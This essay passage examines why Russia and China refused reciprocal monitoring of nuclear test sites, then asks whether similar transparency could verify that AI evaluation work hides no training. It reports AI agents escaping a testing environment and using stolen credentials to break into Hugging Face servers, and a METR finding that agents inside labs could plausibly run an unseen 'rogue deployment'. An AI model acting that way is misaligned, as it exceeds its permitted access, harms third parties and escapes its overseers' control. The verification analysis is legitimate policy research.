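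Participants and analysts have offered five main explanations: Russia wanted the United States to ratify the CTBT first, the sites hold secrets, the benefits would be unequal, the war in Ukraine ended cooperation, or the American offer was too informal to answer. The order of events helps to tell these apart, because some refusals came before their supposed cause.

### Ratification first

The earliest refusal came from the United States. In 1996 Jones and von Hippel urged the Department of Energy to let an independent panel review the need for each subcritical experiment, to study alternatives above ground, and to arrange measures that would convince other countries. The department thought its JASON advisers had already reviewed the need, and it agreed to support a JASON study of the alternatives. But Jones and von Hippel reported in 1997 that the department had still not agreed to give other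 countries any physical data on whether the experiments stayed subcritical, and they did not say why. The Senate had not yet voted on the treaty and there was no war in Ukraine, so officials must have had another reason, most likely secrecy.

President Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in 1997, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. Opponents questioned whether existing technology could detect violations, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. They could also point to statements by Russian officials. Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet technical team in Nevada in 1988, was by then a senior figure in Russia's atomic energy ministry. *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) quotes him as saying in April 1999 that Russia would conduct hydronuclear experiments with "practically no release of nuclear energy". Senator Richard Shelby brought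 up Mikhailov's statements in the Senate hearings. A declassified CIA brief from May 1999 describes Mikhailov as "pressing for" such experiments, which suggests that he did not yet have permission.

Russia ratified the treaty in June 2000, after Presidents Putin and Clinton had mentioned ratification in a joint statement that month (Starchak 2023, *Russia's Withdrawal From the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Is an Own Goal*). After that, Russian diplomats could answer any American complaint about Novaya Zemlya by telling Washington to ratify too.

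Igor Sergeev, Putin's adviser on strategic stability, made the Russian offer in New York on 11 November 2001, at a conference on bringing the treaty into force. He said Russia was prepared to suggest verification measures at test ranges "going far beyond the Treaty provisions", and to suggest them to the United States first. His examples were exchanges of geological data and of the results of "certain experiments", and additional sensors. Geological data would have helped each side convert the other's seismic magnitudes into yields. The sensors could in principle have included radiation detectors, but Sergeev did not say what they would measure.

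The United States boycotted the conference, so no American delegation was there to ask about the offer. Zee News' *Russia offers US extra nuke verification if it ratifies treaty* presented American ratification as the condition. In his own text, however, Sergeev proposed the measures for the period after the treaty's entry into force. American ratification alone would not have been enough, because entry into force also depended on India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not even signed.

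The Bush administration does not appear to have answered, and within six months the two governments were trading accusations. Bleek (2002) reports in *U.S. Officials Claim Russia Preparing for Nuclear Test* that officials briefed members of Congress in April and May 2002 on intelligence about preparations at Novaya Zemlya. Russia's Foreign Ministry said it was only keeping the site ready. A senior American official said the episode showed why the administration considered the CTBT unverifiable.

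Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman who had attended one of the briefings, persuaded the House of Representatives to call for weapons scientists to make joint visits to both countries' test sites, without waiting for ratification. The Senate's version of the bill had no similar provision, and no programme of visits seems to have followed.

### The accusations of 2019 and Berdennikov's reply

In May 2019 Robert Ashley, who headed the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. About two weeks later the agency dropped the "probably" and said that Russia had conducted tests "that have created nuclear yield". Von Hippel noted that the administration would say only that the tests took place after Russia signed the treaty in 1996.

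The wording also left it unclear what Russia had done wrong, because American subcritical experiments create a little nuclear yield too. The State Department's 2020 compliance report, which Schneider quotes, admitted that the United States did not know how many supercritical experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. The 2022 report, written under President Biden, was firmer about the past. It said that some Russian activities since 1996 had failed to adhere to the standard, and referred readers to a classified annex for more. Administrations of both parties therefore made much the same charge, which makes a purely political invention less likely, but neither published evidence that anyone else could check.

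Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov denied to TASS in April 2020 that Russia had taken any steps that departed from its moratorium or from the treaty.

The fullest Russian explanation for refusing access came two months later from Grigory Berdennikov, who had led Russia's delegation in the treaty talks and had since left government. In Kommersant's *US allegations are not backed up by any evidence* (2020), Berdennikov agreed with American experts on the physics. A very small nuclear test in a tunnel or a steel chamber can escape notice, he said, and only an inspection with samples from the spot can show whether a chain reaction took place. From this he concluded that the American accusations could not rest on evidence. (Secret intelligence could also supply some.)

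Asked whether Russia could let the Americans in without the treaty, Berdennikov called it "out of the question". He said the information was too sensitive, and that an inspection would give the United States practically everything it could get under the treaty without requiring it to take on any obligations, which would leave it little reason to ratify.

### The American offer of 2023

In a speech on 19 June 2023, NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby named Russia and China and said she looked forward to working with them on "bi- or tri-lateral" confidence-building measures (Hruby, 2023, *Remarks by NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at the CTBT*). But in the central sentence, on radiation detectors at each other's experiments, she said only that the United States was "open to working with others to develop a regime", without naming an experiment that a Russian or Chinese team could attend.

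Time reported that American officials raised the subject again in September, on the sidelines of an International Atomic Energy Agency meeting in Vienna. Arms Control Today described this as an invitation for observers to take radiation measurements in Nevada. Corey Hinderstein of the NNSA said of the American moratorium, "We have no problem with proving it."

Ryabkov answered on 2 October that Russia had received no concrete proposal and that receiving one would make no difference. On 2 November Putin rescinded Russia's ratification of the CTBT. The next day TASS reported a fuller reply that Ryabkov had given in an interview with Kommersant. He said the Americans had raised the idea behind closed doors "on the margins", which did not count as an official invitation, and that he and his colleagues would refuse to take part even if they received a written offer. He also said the United States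 had done nothing for years to ratify the treaty, and that it was wrong to shift attention to "quasi-transparency".

Meanwhile, the chemical explosion in Nevada on 18 October had given Russian politicians something to complain about. "We do not know what exactly the Americans have blown up underground," said Konstantin Kosachyov, deputy speaker of the upper house (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Hruby had said in June that the NNSA intended to invite observers to future chemical explosions and to work towards observation of subcritical experiments. It is not publicly known whether anyone invited Russia to this explosion, but Moscow showed no interest in asking for an invitation.

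By December, Hruby was discouraged. In the interview with Kimball and Giacomo, she said there was no "positive vibe" and the response felt more like a challenge than a discussion, with others telling the Americans to offer more. The NNSA had done enough work to believe the idea was feasible but was waiting for some interest before preparing a detailed proposal. Hruby could not decide alone to go further, because the White House and Congress would both have a say. Kimball wrote early in 2024 that the dialogue had not begun.

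Russian officials later changed their account. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said in TASS's *No reports yet of US starting preparations for nuclear tests* (November 2025) that the Americans had invited Russia and others to Nevada "a few years ago". He called the invitation "cheap propaganda", or perhaps a way to get Russia to invite Americans to Novaya Zemlya in return. Hruby had proposed that exchange publicly.

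### China's silence and denials

China does not appear to have publicly answered Hruby's offer. American and Chinese officials held arms control talks on 6 November 2023, but neither government has said whether they discussed observation. A State Department official said afterwards that the Americans had learned nothing new.

Russia also once expressed interest in reciprocal measures at test sites with China, but China did not share that interest, according to Starchak. WTOP reported that Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, complained that China makes monitoring difficult and cited its refusal to allow seismic stations near Lop Nur. The State Department said in its 2020 report that China had frequently blocked the flow of data from monitoring stations on its territory, for up to a year at a time. The last two claims come from the American side of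 the dispute.

American accusations against China grew stronger over the same years. According to Arms Control Today, the State Department had earlier written that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not conclude that any of them broke the moratorium. In February 2026 it directly accused China of nuclear explosive tests. In AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026), Yeaw put the yield of the 22 June 2020 event at about 10 tons, assuming the charge was packed tightly into hard rock.

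Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusation "entirely groundless" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026). Mao also said that China supported the CTBT and honoured the moratorium, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop seeking pretexts for resuming nuclear tests* (2026). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026) argues that Beijing habitually repeats developing countries' calls for a test ban while refusing to join disarmament talks.

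### Testing "on an equal basis"

In October 2025 President Trump made the accusations a reason for American tests, saying he had ordered testing "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. Energy Secretary Wright explained that these would be "noncritical explosions", but this did not settle the matter, because Vice President Vance had said that "sometimes you need to test" the arsenal to make sure it works, and Secretary of War Hegseth had spoken of "resuming testing". Schneider, a former Pentagon official who supports the order, believes that Trump clearly meant nuclear explosions and that the Energy Department's bureaucracy tried to retract this. Senator Tom Cotton then said the CIA had confirmed to him that Russia and China had both conducted supercritical tests.

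On 5 November 2025 Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, proposed that preparations for full-scale tests at Novaya Zemlya begin immediately. Putin did not agree. He told his ministries and security services to gather more information on American plans and submit coordinated proposals, as Meduza's *Russian defense minister proposes preparations for full-scale nuclear tests* reported. Chatham House's *Russia and the US put nuclear testing back on the table* (2025) links the instruction to uncertainty about what Trump had meant.

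Russia also offered to discuss the American allegations of secret tests on 11 November, according to AFP's *Russia offers US nuclear talks in bid to ease tensions* (2025). Kyiv Post's *Kremlin Offers to Discuss Trump’s Claim That Russia Violated Nuclear Treaty* reported Foreign Minister Lavrov as saying that Moscow had contacted the White House "immediately" after Trump's announcement and was still waiting for clarification. Talks about the allegations would have been an obvious place to bring up detectors, but they do not seem to have taken place.

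The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* (Liang, 2025) reported that Putin had offered the previous September to keep observing the treaty's central limits for a year if the United States did too. Trump at first signalled that he was open to this, but nothing came of it. Later that February, Yeaw said the United States would return to testing. He ruled out huge atmospheric explosions and said the United States would match the standard set by China and Russia. In April, Ryabkov complained in TASS's *Russia takes note of US statement on readiness to resume nuclear tests* that Washington had declared itself ready to test as soon as the president ordered it. Neither country appears to have conducted a nuclear explosion since.

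As of early December 2026, the Trump administration is not known to have renewed Hruby's offer or publicly withdrawn it. Ulyanov said in 2025 that American officials still spoke proudly of having invited everyone to Nevada. The only recent development has been the informal discussion with China about reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, which became public in October 2026.

US testing policy makes the offer harder to repeat. Foreign detectors in Nevada would help the United States prove that its tests are subcritical, if Wright's description holds, but they would record an American violation if the administration instead matches what it says Russia and China have done.

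### What ratification could have changed

Russia's demand for ratification has the longest record of the five explanations. It appears in Sergeev's speech in 2001, Berdennikov's interview in 2020 and Ryabkov's reply in 2023. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Time that Moscow would have treated the American offer "with great skepticism even in much better times" and pointed to the missing ratification.

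Russia's argument against admitting American experts deserves consideration. Russia had accepted a treaty with intrusive inspections, while the United States, which accused it of cheating, had not ratified that treaty. Letting the experts in would give up one of the few things Russia could offer in return for ratification. In October 2023, a delegate told a UN committee that Moscow's patience had run out, according to the headline of the United Nations' *Moscow May Revoke Ratification of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2023). Russia had by then waited 23 years for the United States to ratify.

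But Berdennikov overstated what the Americans would gain. Treaty inspectors look for traces of a past explosion and would not place a foreign detector beside a planned experiment. He also said that the United States would take on no obligations, although he argued in the same interview that a country that has signed the treaty may not violate it even before ratifying. Ratification would make that existing duty firmer and harder to leave. And he was discussing American access to Russian sites, whereas Hruby later offered access in both directions.

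Russia's refusal worked badly as a bargaining tactic. American opponents of the CTBT said that nobody could verify it, and a closed site on Novaya Zemlya supported their case. The American official who called the treaty unverifiable in 2002 was answering a question about activity there. Senators wanted confidence in verification before they would ratify the treaty, but Russia would not allow the measurements that might have given them that confidence until they did.

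The demand for ratification has made much less sense since November 2023, when Russia became a signatory without ratification, like the United States. Ulyanov did not mention ratification when he explained in a 2025 television interview why Russia had turned the Americans down. One interview is weak evidence of a change in policy, but if Russia wanted only equal legal status, it now has that, and access is no closer.

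The explanation never fitted China well. China has not ratified the treaty either, and it showed no interest in reciprocal measures with Russia, which may well have been waiting to become a full party at the time.

### Secrets that nobody got round to discussing

Secrecy was the first reason Berdennikov gave, and it probably also explains the American refusal of 1997. Ulyanov's suspicion that the Americans wanted to get into Novaya Zemlya is plausible, since American weapons scientists who visited Lop Nur in 1990 paced out a tunnel and counted cables.

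Still, both countries have accepted such risks before. In 1988 they let each other's teams measure nuclear explosions, with equipment to block the most revealing signals. Sergeev was willing in 2001 to exchange the results of some experiments, and in 2003 Russia flew the head of the CTBTO over Novaya Zemlya. Russia has been strictest about foreigners taking samples and measurements, and more flexible about what its own officials choose to show.

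Secrecy does not explain why the negotiation never started. If it had been the main obstacle in 2023, Russian officials would probably have asked what the detectors would record and whether an information barrier could hide the rest. Hruby claimed to have "several well-considered technical ideas" on this, but Ryabkov asked for none of them. Secrecy might have ended a negotiation later on, and the Americans could well have been the ones who objected, given the neutron-burst experiments planned in Nevada.

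### Who would gain from measurement

No Russian or Chinese official has said in public that reciprocal observation would benefit the United States too much, so this explanation is mostly inferred from the countries' interests. It is strongest for China, which conducted 45 nuclear tests to the United States' 1,054. Starchak adds that in the 1990s China lacked the equipment to simulate tests properly. The United States can use its archive of test data and new underground machines that, according to Kimball, will cost more than $2 billion. Limiting all three countries to subcritical experiments would apply the same rule to each, but it would disadvantage the United States least because it has the most data.

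China makes a similar argument about arms control in general. According to TASS, it calls the American demand that it join arms reduction talks unfair and unreasonable, and says that it has far fewer warheads. Berdennikov noted that Britain and France, both American allies, take the same position and that Washington does not press them in the same way. Beijing gained another reason to insist that the United States go first when the Department of Energy refused a return visit to Nevada in 1994. Yet China's smaller arsenal is a better argument against limits than against measurements, because a detector at Lop Nur would not reduce the number of weapons China has. If reports of the 2026 talks are right that China was the first to suggest reciprocal site visits, it does not object to all openness with a stronger rival.

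The case is weaker for Russia. Starchak argues that it had almost finished modernising its nuclear forces by 2023 and therefore had more to gain than anyone from a working test ban. If so, Russia should have welcomed detectors unless it was secretly conducting hydronuclear tests, and American officials can read its refusal as a sign that it was. But the refusal alone is not proof, because Moscow had given its ratification argument long before anyone offered reciprocal detectors.

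Reciprocal measurement also has a legal drawback for Russia that has received little attention. Berdennikov told Kommersant that, in his opinion, the subcritical experiments planned in Nevada would violate the CTBT. A Russian team that measured one and signed a statement that it had stayed subcritical would be accepting, at least by implication, the American reading of the treaty, under which such experiments are allowed. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in writing that the measurement settles no legal question, but that would require negotiations.

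### Ukraine and the missing invitation

The United States made another nuclear proposal to Russia in 2023, which allows a rough test of the last two explanations. In June, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan suggested that the two countries discuss nuclear risks and a successor to New START. *Russia Still Awaiting Formal U.S. Arms Control Proposal* (Bugos, 2023) reported that Ryabkov objected in July that nothing had arrived in writing. This time the United States did put its proposal in writing.

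| | Observing subcritical experiments | General arms control talks |
|---|---|---|
| First public offer | Hruby's speech, June 2023 | Sullivan's speech, June 2023 |
| Follow-up in September | Remarks on the sidelines in Vienna | Written proposal to Moscow |
| Russian complaint about form | No official invitation | Nothing in writing (before September) |
| Russian answer | Refusal in advance, October and November | Written refusal, December |
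| Main reason given | The United States has not ratified the CTBT | Ukraine and American hostility |

The written proposal failed too. *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2024) describes a note in which the Russian Foreign Ministry called the proposal "completely inappropriate and absolutely untimely" and cited NATO and the conflict around Ukraine. Ryabkov had already told reporters in October that returning to such talks was impossible unless the United States changed its "fundamentally hostile course", according to The Moscow Times. Russia would very probably have rejected a formal letter about Nevada as well.

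The informality still did harm. Hruby was waiting for interest before offering details, while Ryabkov could say that he had seen nothing to be interested in. A written invitation to a named experiment, such as the one the NNSA fired on 14 May 2024, would have required Moscow to refuse something specific, and other governments could have judged that refusal. Russia's 2001 offer was also informal. Sergeev made it in a few sentences of a speech, with no American delegation in the hall.

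The war in Ukraine is a good explanation for the tone of Russia's replies in 2023 and for its refusal to talk at all. Jeffrey Lewis told Time that the Russians were "trying to hold hostage anything they can", and Starchak interprets the withdrawal of ratification the same way. *Scenes from Nonproliferation*, from the Russian institute PIR Center, similarly describes the abandonment of earlier commitments as a signal that there would be no more business as usual, even on nuclear matters.

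But the war cannot explain refusals that came before it, and by the autumn of 2025, with the fighting still going on, it was no longer an absolute barrier. Putin proposed keeping the New START limits, and his government offered to discuss the allegations of secret tests. Neither proposal included access to Novaya Zemlya, so the older objections to visits may have remained. Most likely, objections over ratification and secrecy kept the site closed before 2022, and the war then removed any Russian interest in discussing how to open it.

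### The American case against relying on visits

Some Americans doubt such an arrangement would be worth having even if Russia agreed. The official who defended the Bush administration's position in 2002 said that if a country set out to test deceptively, "we might not be able to pick that up".

Schneider has collected the evidence that makes American sceptics expect deception, though he does not discuss visits. According to another declassified CIA report, Mikhailov argued in an article that hydronuclear experiments were "far more useful" for weapons development than subcritical ones. He evidently knew the difference and preferred the kind that the United States considers illegal. According to a later account, the director of the weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk told his hosts at Livermore in 2003 that Russia was conducting hydronuclear experiments with yields too small to detect. The US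 National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2002 that Russia, with its experience, could develop a 10-ton weapon using only hydronuclear tests in the kilogram range. If so, tests far too small for any seismometer to detect could still have some military value.

Schneider's examples vary in strength. One, a series of hydronuclear tests with a total yield of 10 kg, dates from 1994 and 1995, before anyone had signed the CTBT. Another is a Pentagon official's statement that an event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997 had "explosive characteristics". That event was the earthquake under the Kara Sea, and Schneider does not mention that the CIA later dropped the claim that it was nuclear. The remark at Livermore is more serious, but it is second-hand, and the Russian director may have used "hydronuclear" more loosely than American officials do. Cotton's account of the CIA's view carries more weight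 than any of these, though outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind it.

Observers at a declared laboratory could not rule out Russian tests elsewhere, and secret tests might need little infrastructure. According to Schneider, Boris Litvinov, for decades the chief weapons designer at Chelyabinsk, told the former Los Alamos director Siegfried Hecker that his teams had done hydronuclear tests in a small surface trench and then used bulldozers to cover the site. A detector under Novaya Zemlya would not have picked up those tests.

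## Could voluntary transparency verify permitted AI evaluation work?

A limit on AI development would raise much the same problem as the test ban. Suppose two rival countries agree not to train more capable AI models for a year, but allow each other to keep evaluating their existing models. Both would want this exception because developers use evaluation to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon or tends to deceive its users. But training and evaluation run on the same chips in the same buildings, just as a hydronuclear test could use the same tunnel as a subcritical experiment. Each country would have to show the other that the work it called evaluation did not include training.

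No two governments are known to have made such an agreement, but a recent American proposal comes close. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, outlined possible US legislation for the most capable models and suggested that a developer should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The developer would presumably test the model during the wait, and somebody would have to check that the developer did nothing else with it.

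### Where the legal line would go

An AI model of this kind consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. The program handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In training, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how far off its output is and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In an evaluation, testers give the model tasks and record what it writes, normally without changing the weights.

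The simplest legal line would therefore be a ban on changing the weights. Like the zero-yield standard, it would depend on a technical fact, not intentions. But some thorough evaluations change the weights on purpose. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can look less capable than it is, so testers may train the refusals out of a copy to measure what it can do. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI went further and trained copies to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. A strict ban would rule out such tests, while an exception for them would make cheating easier to hide. Even if the host promised to delete the copies, nobody could prove that no others existed.

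The line also misses ways a developer can improve a model's performance without changing its weights, such as giving it better tools or more time on each problem.

If the two countries accepted this line anyway, each would want to know which model the other had tested, whether the weights had stayed the same, what else the chips had been doing and where the recorded answers went. The measures for subcritical experiments all have rough counterparts:

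| Nuclear measure | AI counterpart | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Published test plans and results | What the developer has committed itself to | Whether the developer also did something else |
| Guided visit | Evaluators working inside the developer | Plans, records and what staff say | Work that staff conceal or do elsewhere |
| Radiation detector | Cryptographic proof tying each answer to fixed weights | Which weights produced an answer | Whether anyone trained a copy |
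| Radiation detector | Re-running sampled work; monitoring data-centre traffic | Whether the chips did the work that the host declared | Small training runs that fit inside the margin of error |

### A factor of four

The radiation methods work because the largest hydronuclear test emits about ten orders of magnitude more radiation than a subcritical experiment with a commercial neutron source. In a data centre, the most obvious measure is the number of arithmetic operations, which differs far less between permitted and prohibited work.

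Take a model with $N = 10^{11}$ active parameters, meaning those that it uses for each token. Generating a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. A test in which the model writes $T = 10^9$ tokens therefore needs about

$$C_{\text{test}} \approx 2NT = 2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^9 = 2 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. To train on those tokens, the computer has to run the model on them again, which costs another $2NT$, and then work backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, which costs about $4NT$. Training adds

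$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6NT = 6 \times 10^{20}$$

The banned activity, a test followed by training on the answers, comes to $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or four times the permitted one. (This leaves out the cost of reading the questions and some extra work on long texts.)

A cheat could easily narrow the gap by keeping only a model's best answers for training, as developers often do. The table also includes that case and a new model of the same size trained from scratch on $10^{13}$ tokens.

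| Activity | Operations | Compared with the test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | $2 \times 10^{20}$ | 1 |
| Test, then training on the best tenth of the answers | $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 1.3 |
| Test, then training on all the answers | $8 \times 10^{20}$ | 4 |
| Training a new model from scratch | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | 30,000 |

The last row is encouraging. If the two countries agreed on a limit for computing used in evaluation, even a crude meter would show that nobody had trained a large new model under that heading. Smaller training runs on an existing model are harder to rule out, and they can matter a great deal. In reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to improve reasoning and coding, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. An evaluation with automatic scoring involves all of these steps except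 the last.

Chip time distinguishes the two activities even less well than the operation count does. Suppose a chip can do $10^{15}$ operations a second, and that text generation uses 10 percent of this capacity and training 40 percent, which are plausible round numbers. The test then takes about 556 chip-hours and the training 417, so a cheat who does both needs 1.75 times as much chip time as an honest tester. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the extra training would take the site's full capacity for 15 seconds, so metering the site's electricity would not help to detect it.

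The host could also reuse the model's answers. It could run an honest evaluation under full observation, keep the transcripts and train on them a year later in another building. A billion tokens of text takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The debris of a subcritical experiment has no comparable use, although the measurements do help weapons designers, which was Ryabkov's complaint about the American experiment of May 2024. Destroying the transcripts would prevent their reuse, but inspectors need them to check the test afterwards. The two sides could encrypt the transcripts so that neither could read them alone, but the host would first have produced them on its own machines, where it could have copied them.

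### Published plans and results

A good notice would give the test dates, the number of tokens, the chips involved and the plan for the transcripts. It would also identify the model by a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. To keep its questions secret until the test was over, a developer could publish a hash of the test plan first and release the plan later. Readers could then confirm that the developer had not dropped the tests that went badly.

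Announcing test dates in advance would be less useful for AI than for nuclear experiments in Nevada, where other countries can use the dates to decide when to watch the site. A busy data centre looks the same from outside on the day of an AI test as on any other day.

For some models, however, readers can check the results more thoroughly than anyone can check a notice from the NNSA. When a developer publishes the weights, anybody with enough chips can repeat the test. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could test without an invitation because their weights are public. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The results applied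 only to the released models, though, and gave no information about what DeepSeek was training at the time.

Most leading American models have secret weights, so the public depends on developers' accounts of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has checked several such accounts against private information. METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, and that it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

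METR judged Anthropic's next report more favorably but again disagreed on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A foreign government with only the published reports would have had trouble finding either weakness.

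Some outside evaluations also depend on the developer's word. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), its evaluation of GPT-5 used an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI filled in. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Relying on such answers is reasonable between organisations that mostly trust each other, but a rival would find them about as unconvincing as the NNSA's statement that an experiment "performed as predicted".

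### Rivals testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic, two direct competitors, tried a form of reciprocal measurement in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and in August both published reports titled *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. The testers used each company's developer API, and both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

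OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In its tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and made more mistakes. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and found that o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help a simulated user with harmful requests. Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which is some evidence that they reported honestly.

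The exchange verified little. Each company sent text to the other's servers and received text back. Neither saw weights, training records or data centres, and neither could confirm which model had produced the answers. The exchange also concerned how the models behaved, so it could not have shown whether either company was training models that summer.

A dispute that August showed how closely testing resembles development. Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of the terms of service. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard practice, and Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. But the company running the model receives prompts from the same customer in both cases, and a request to solve a hard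 programming problem may come from someone testing the model or someone who wants to use the code.

Government institutes have also tested models together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led a pilot for an international network, in which several teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public. The tests covered academic knowledge, hallucination and performance in different languages, and the teams found that small differences in method could affect the scores. The network's third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and focused more on testing methods than on scores. These exercises are useful preparation because inspectors who get different scores from the same model need to know whether that is normal before they accuse anyone. But the participants were friendly governments, and China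 does not belong to the network.

The United States and China do not appear to have exchanged tests. Amodei approves of White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline carries notices after something has gone wrong but gives neither country a way to check them.

The United States publishes more about its subcritical experiments than China does. Access to AI models is also unequal, but in the other direction. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs secret. If each side only opened its models to the other's tests, China would therefore gain more new access than the United States would.

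### Evaluators inside a developer

Visitors touring the Nevada test site see what their hosts have chosen for that day, while an evaluator who works inside an AI company for months can read internal messages, ask follow-up questions and notice when an answer changes. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It says it is doing this because it wants to account publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions.

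By then METR had been working there for two months, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. The evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, and said they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

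This study did not check compliance with any limit, but its access was close to what such a check would need. An inspector trying to find out whether a company had stopped training would ask for its records of training compute. The study's roughly 27 person-weeks also far exceeded the two hours spent underground.

However, outside readers could not trace how the evaluators reached their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. The freedom from a veto that Boero reported is therefore real but limited, because readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

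Some Americans doubt that METR is a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison is badly misleading because a bank cannot send its regulator away.

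The objection about authority is sound. The objection about independence is weaker, because METR has twice published criticism of how Anthropic assessed its own risks. But a Chinese official would have little reason to decide whether METR is independent, because an American nonprofit inside an American company is in much the same position as the American think tanks that toured Nevada in 2023. To convince Beijing, the team would have to include people Beijing had chosen, and they would work for the kind of competitor the redactions are meant to keep information from.

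Evaluators also need employees to feel free to talk to them. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a dispute over this at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

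Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. A letter by the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful with evaluators. An agreement between rivals would need to state in advance which staff may speak to inspectors, what they may discuss, and who decides whether they have disclosed too much. The nuclear proposals have the same gap. Chalmers and Wingo suggest interviewing staff at test sites, but those staff could be prosecuted for saying too much.

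The break-in at Hugging Face raises a problem that has no counterpart at a nuclear test site. A host's declaration may be wrong because the host doesn't know everything its computers are doing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report concluded that AI agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge. If that happened, a company could sign a false declaration in good faith.

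### Proving which weights answered

The host could check that a model stayed the same by comparing hashes of the weight file from before and after the test. Any software engineer can do this today. But a rival cannot compute the hashes without receiving the weights, which are a developer's most valuable secret, and a dishonest host could report the old hash twice. An unchanged file also doesn't show that the host used that file in the test.

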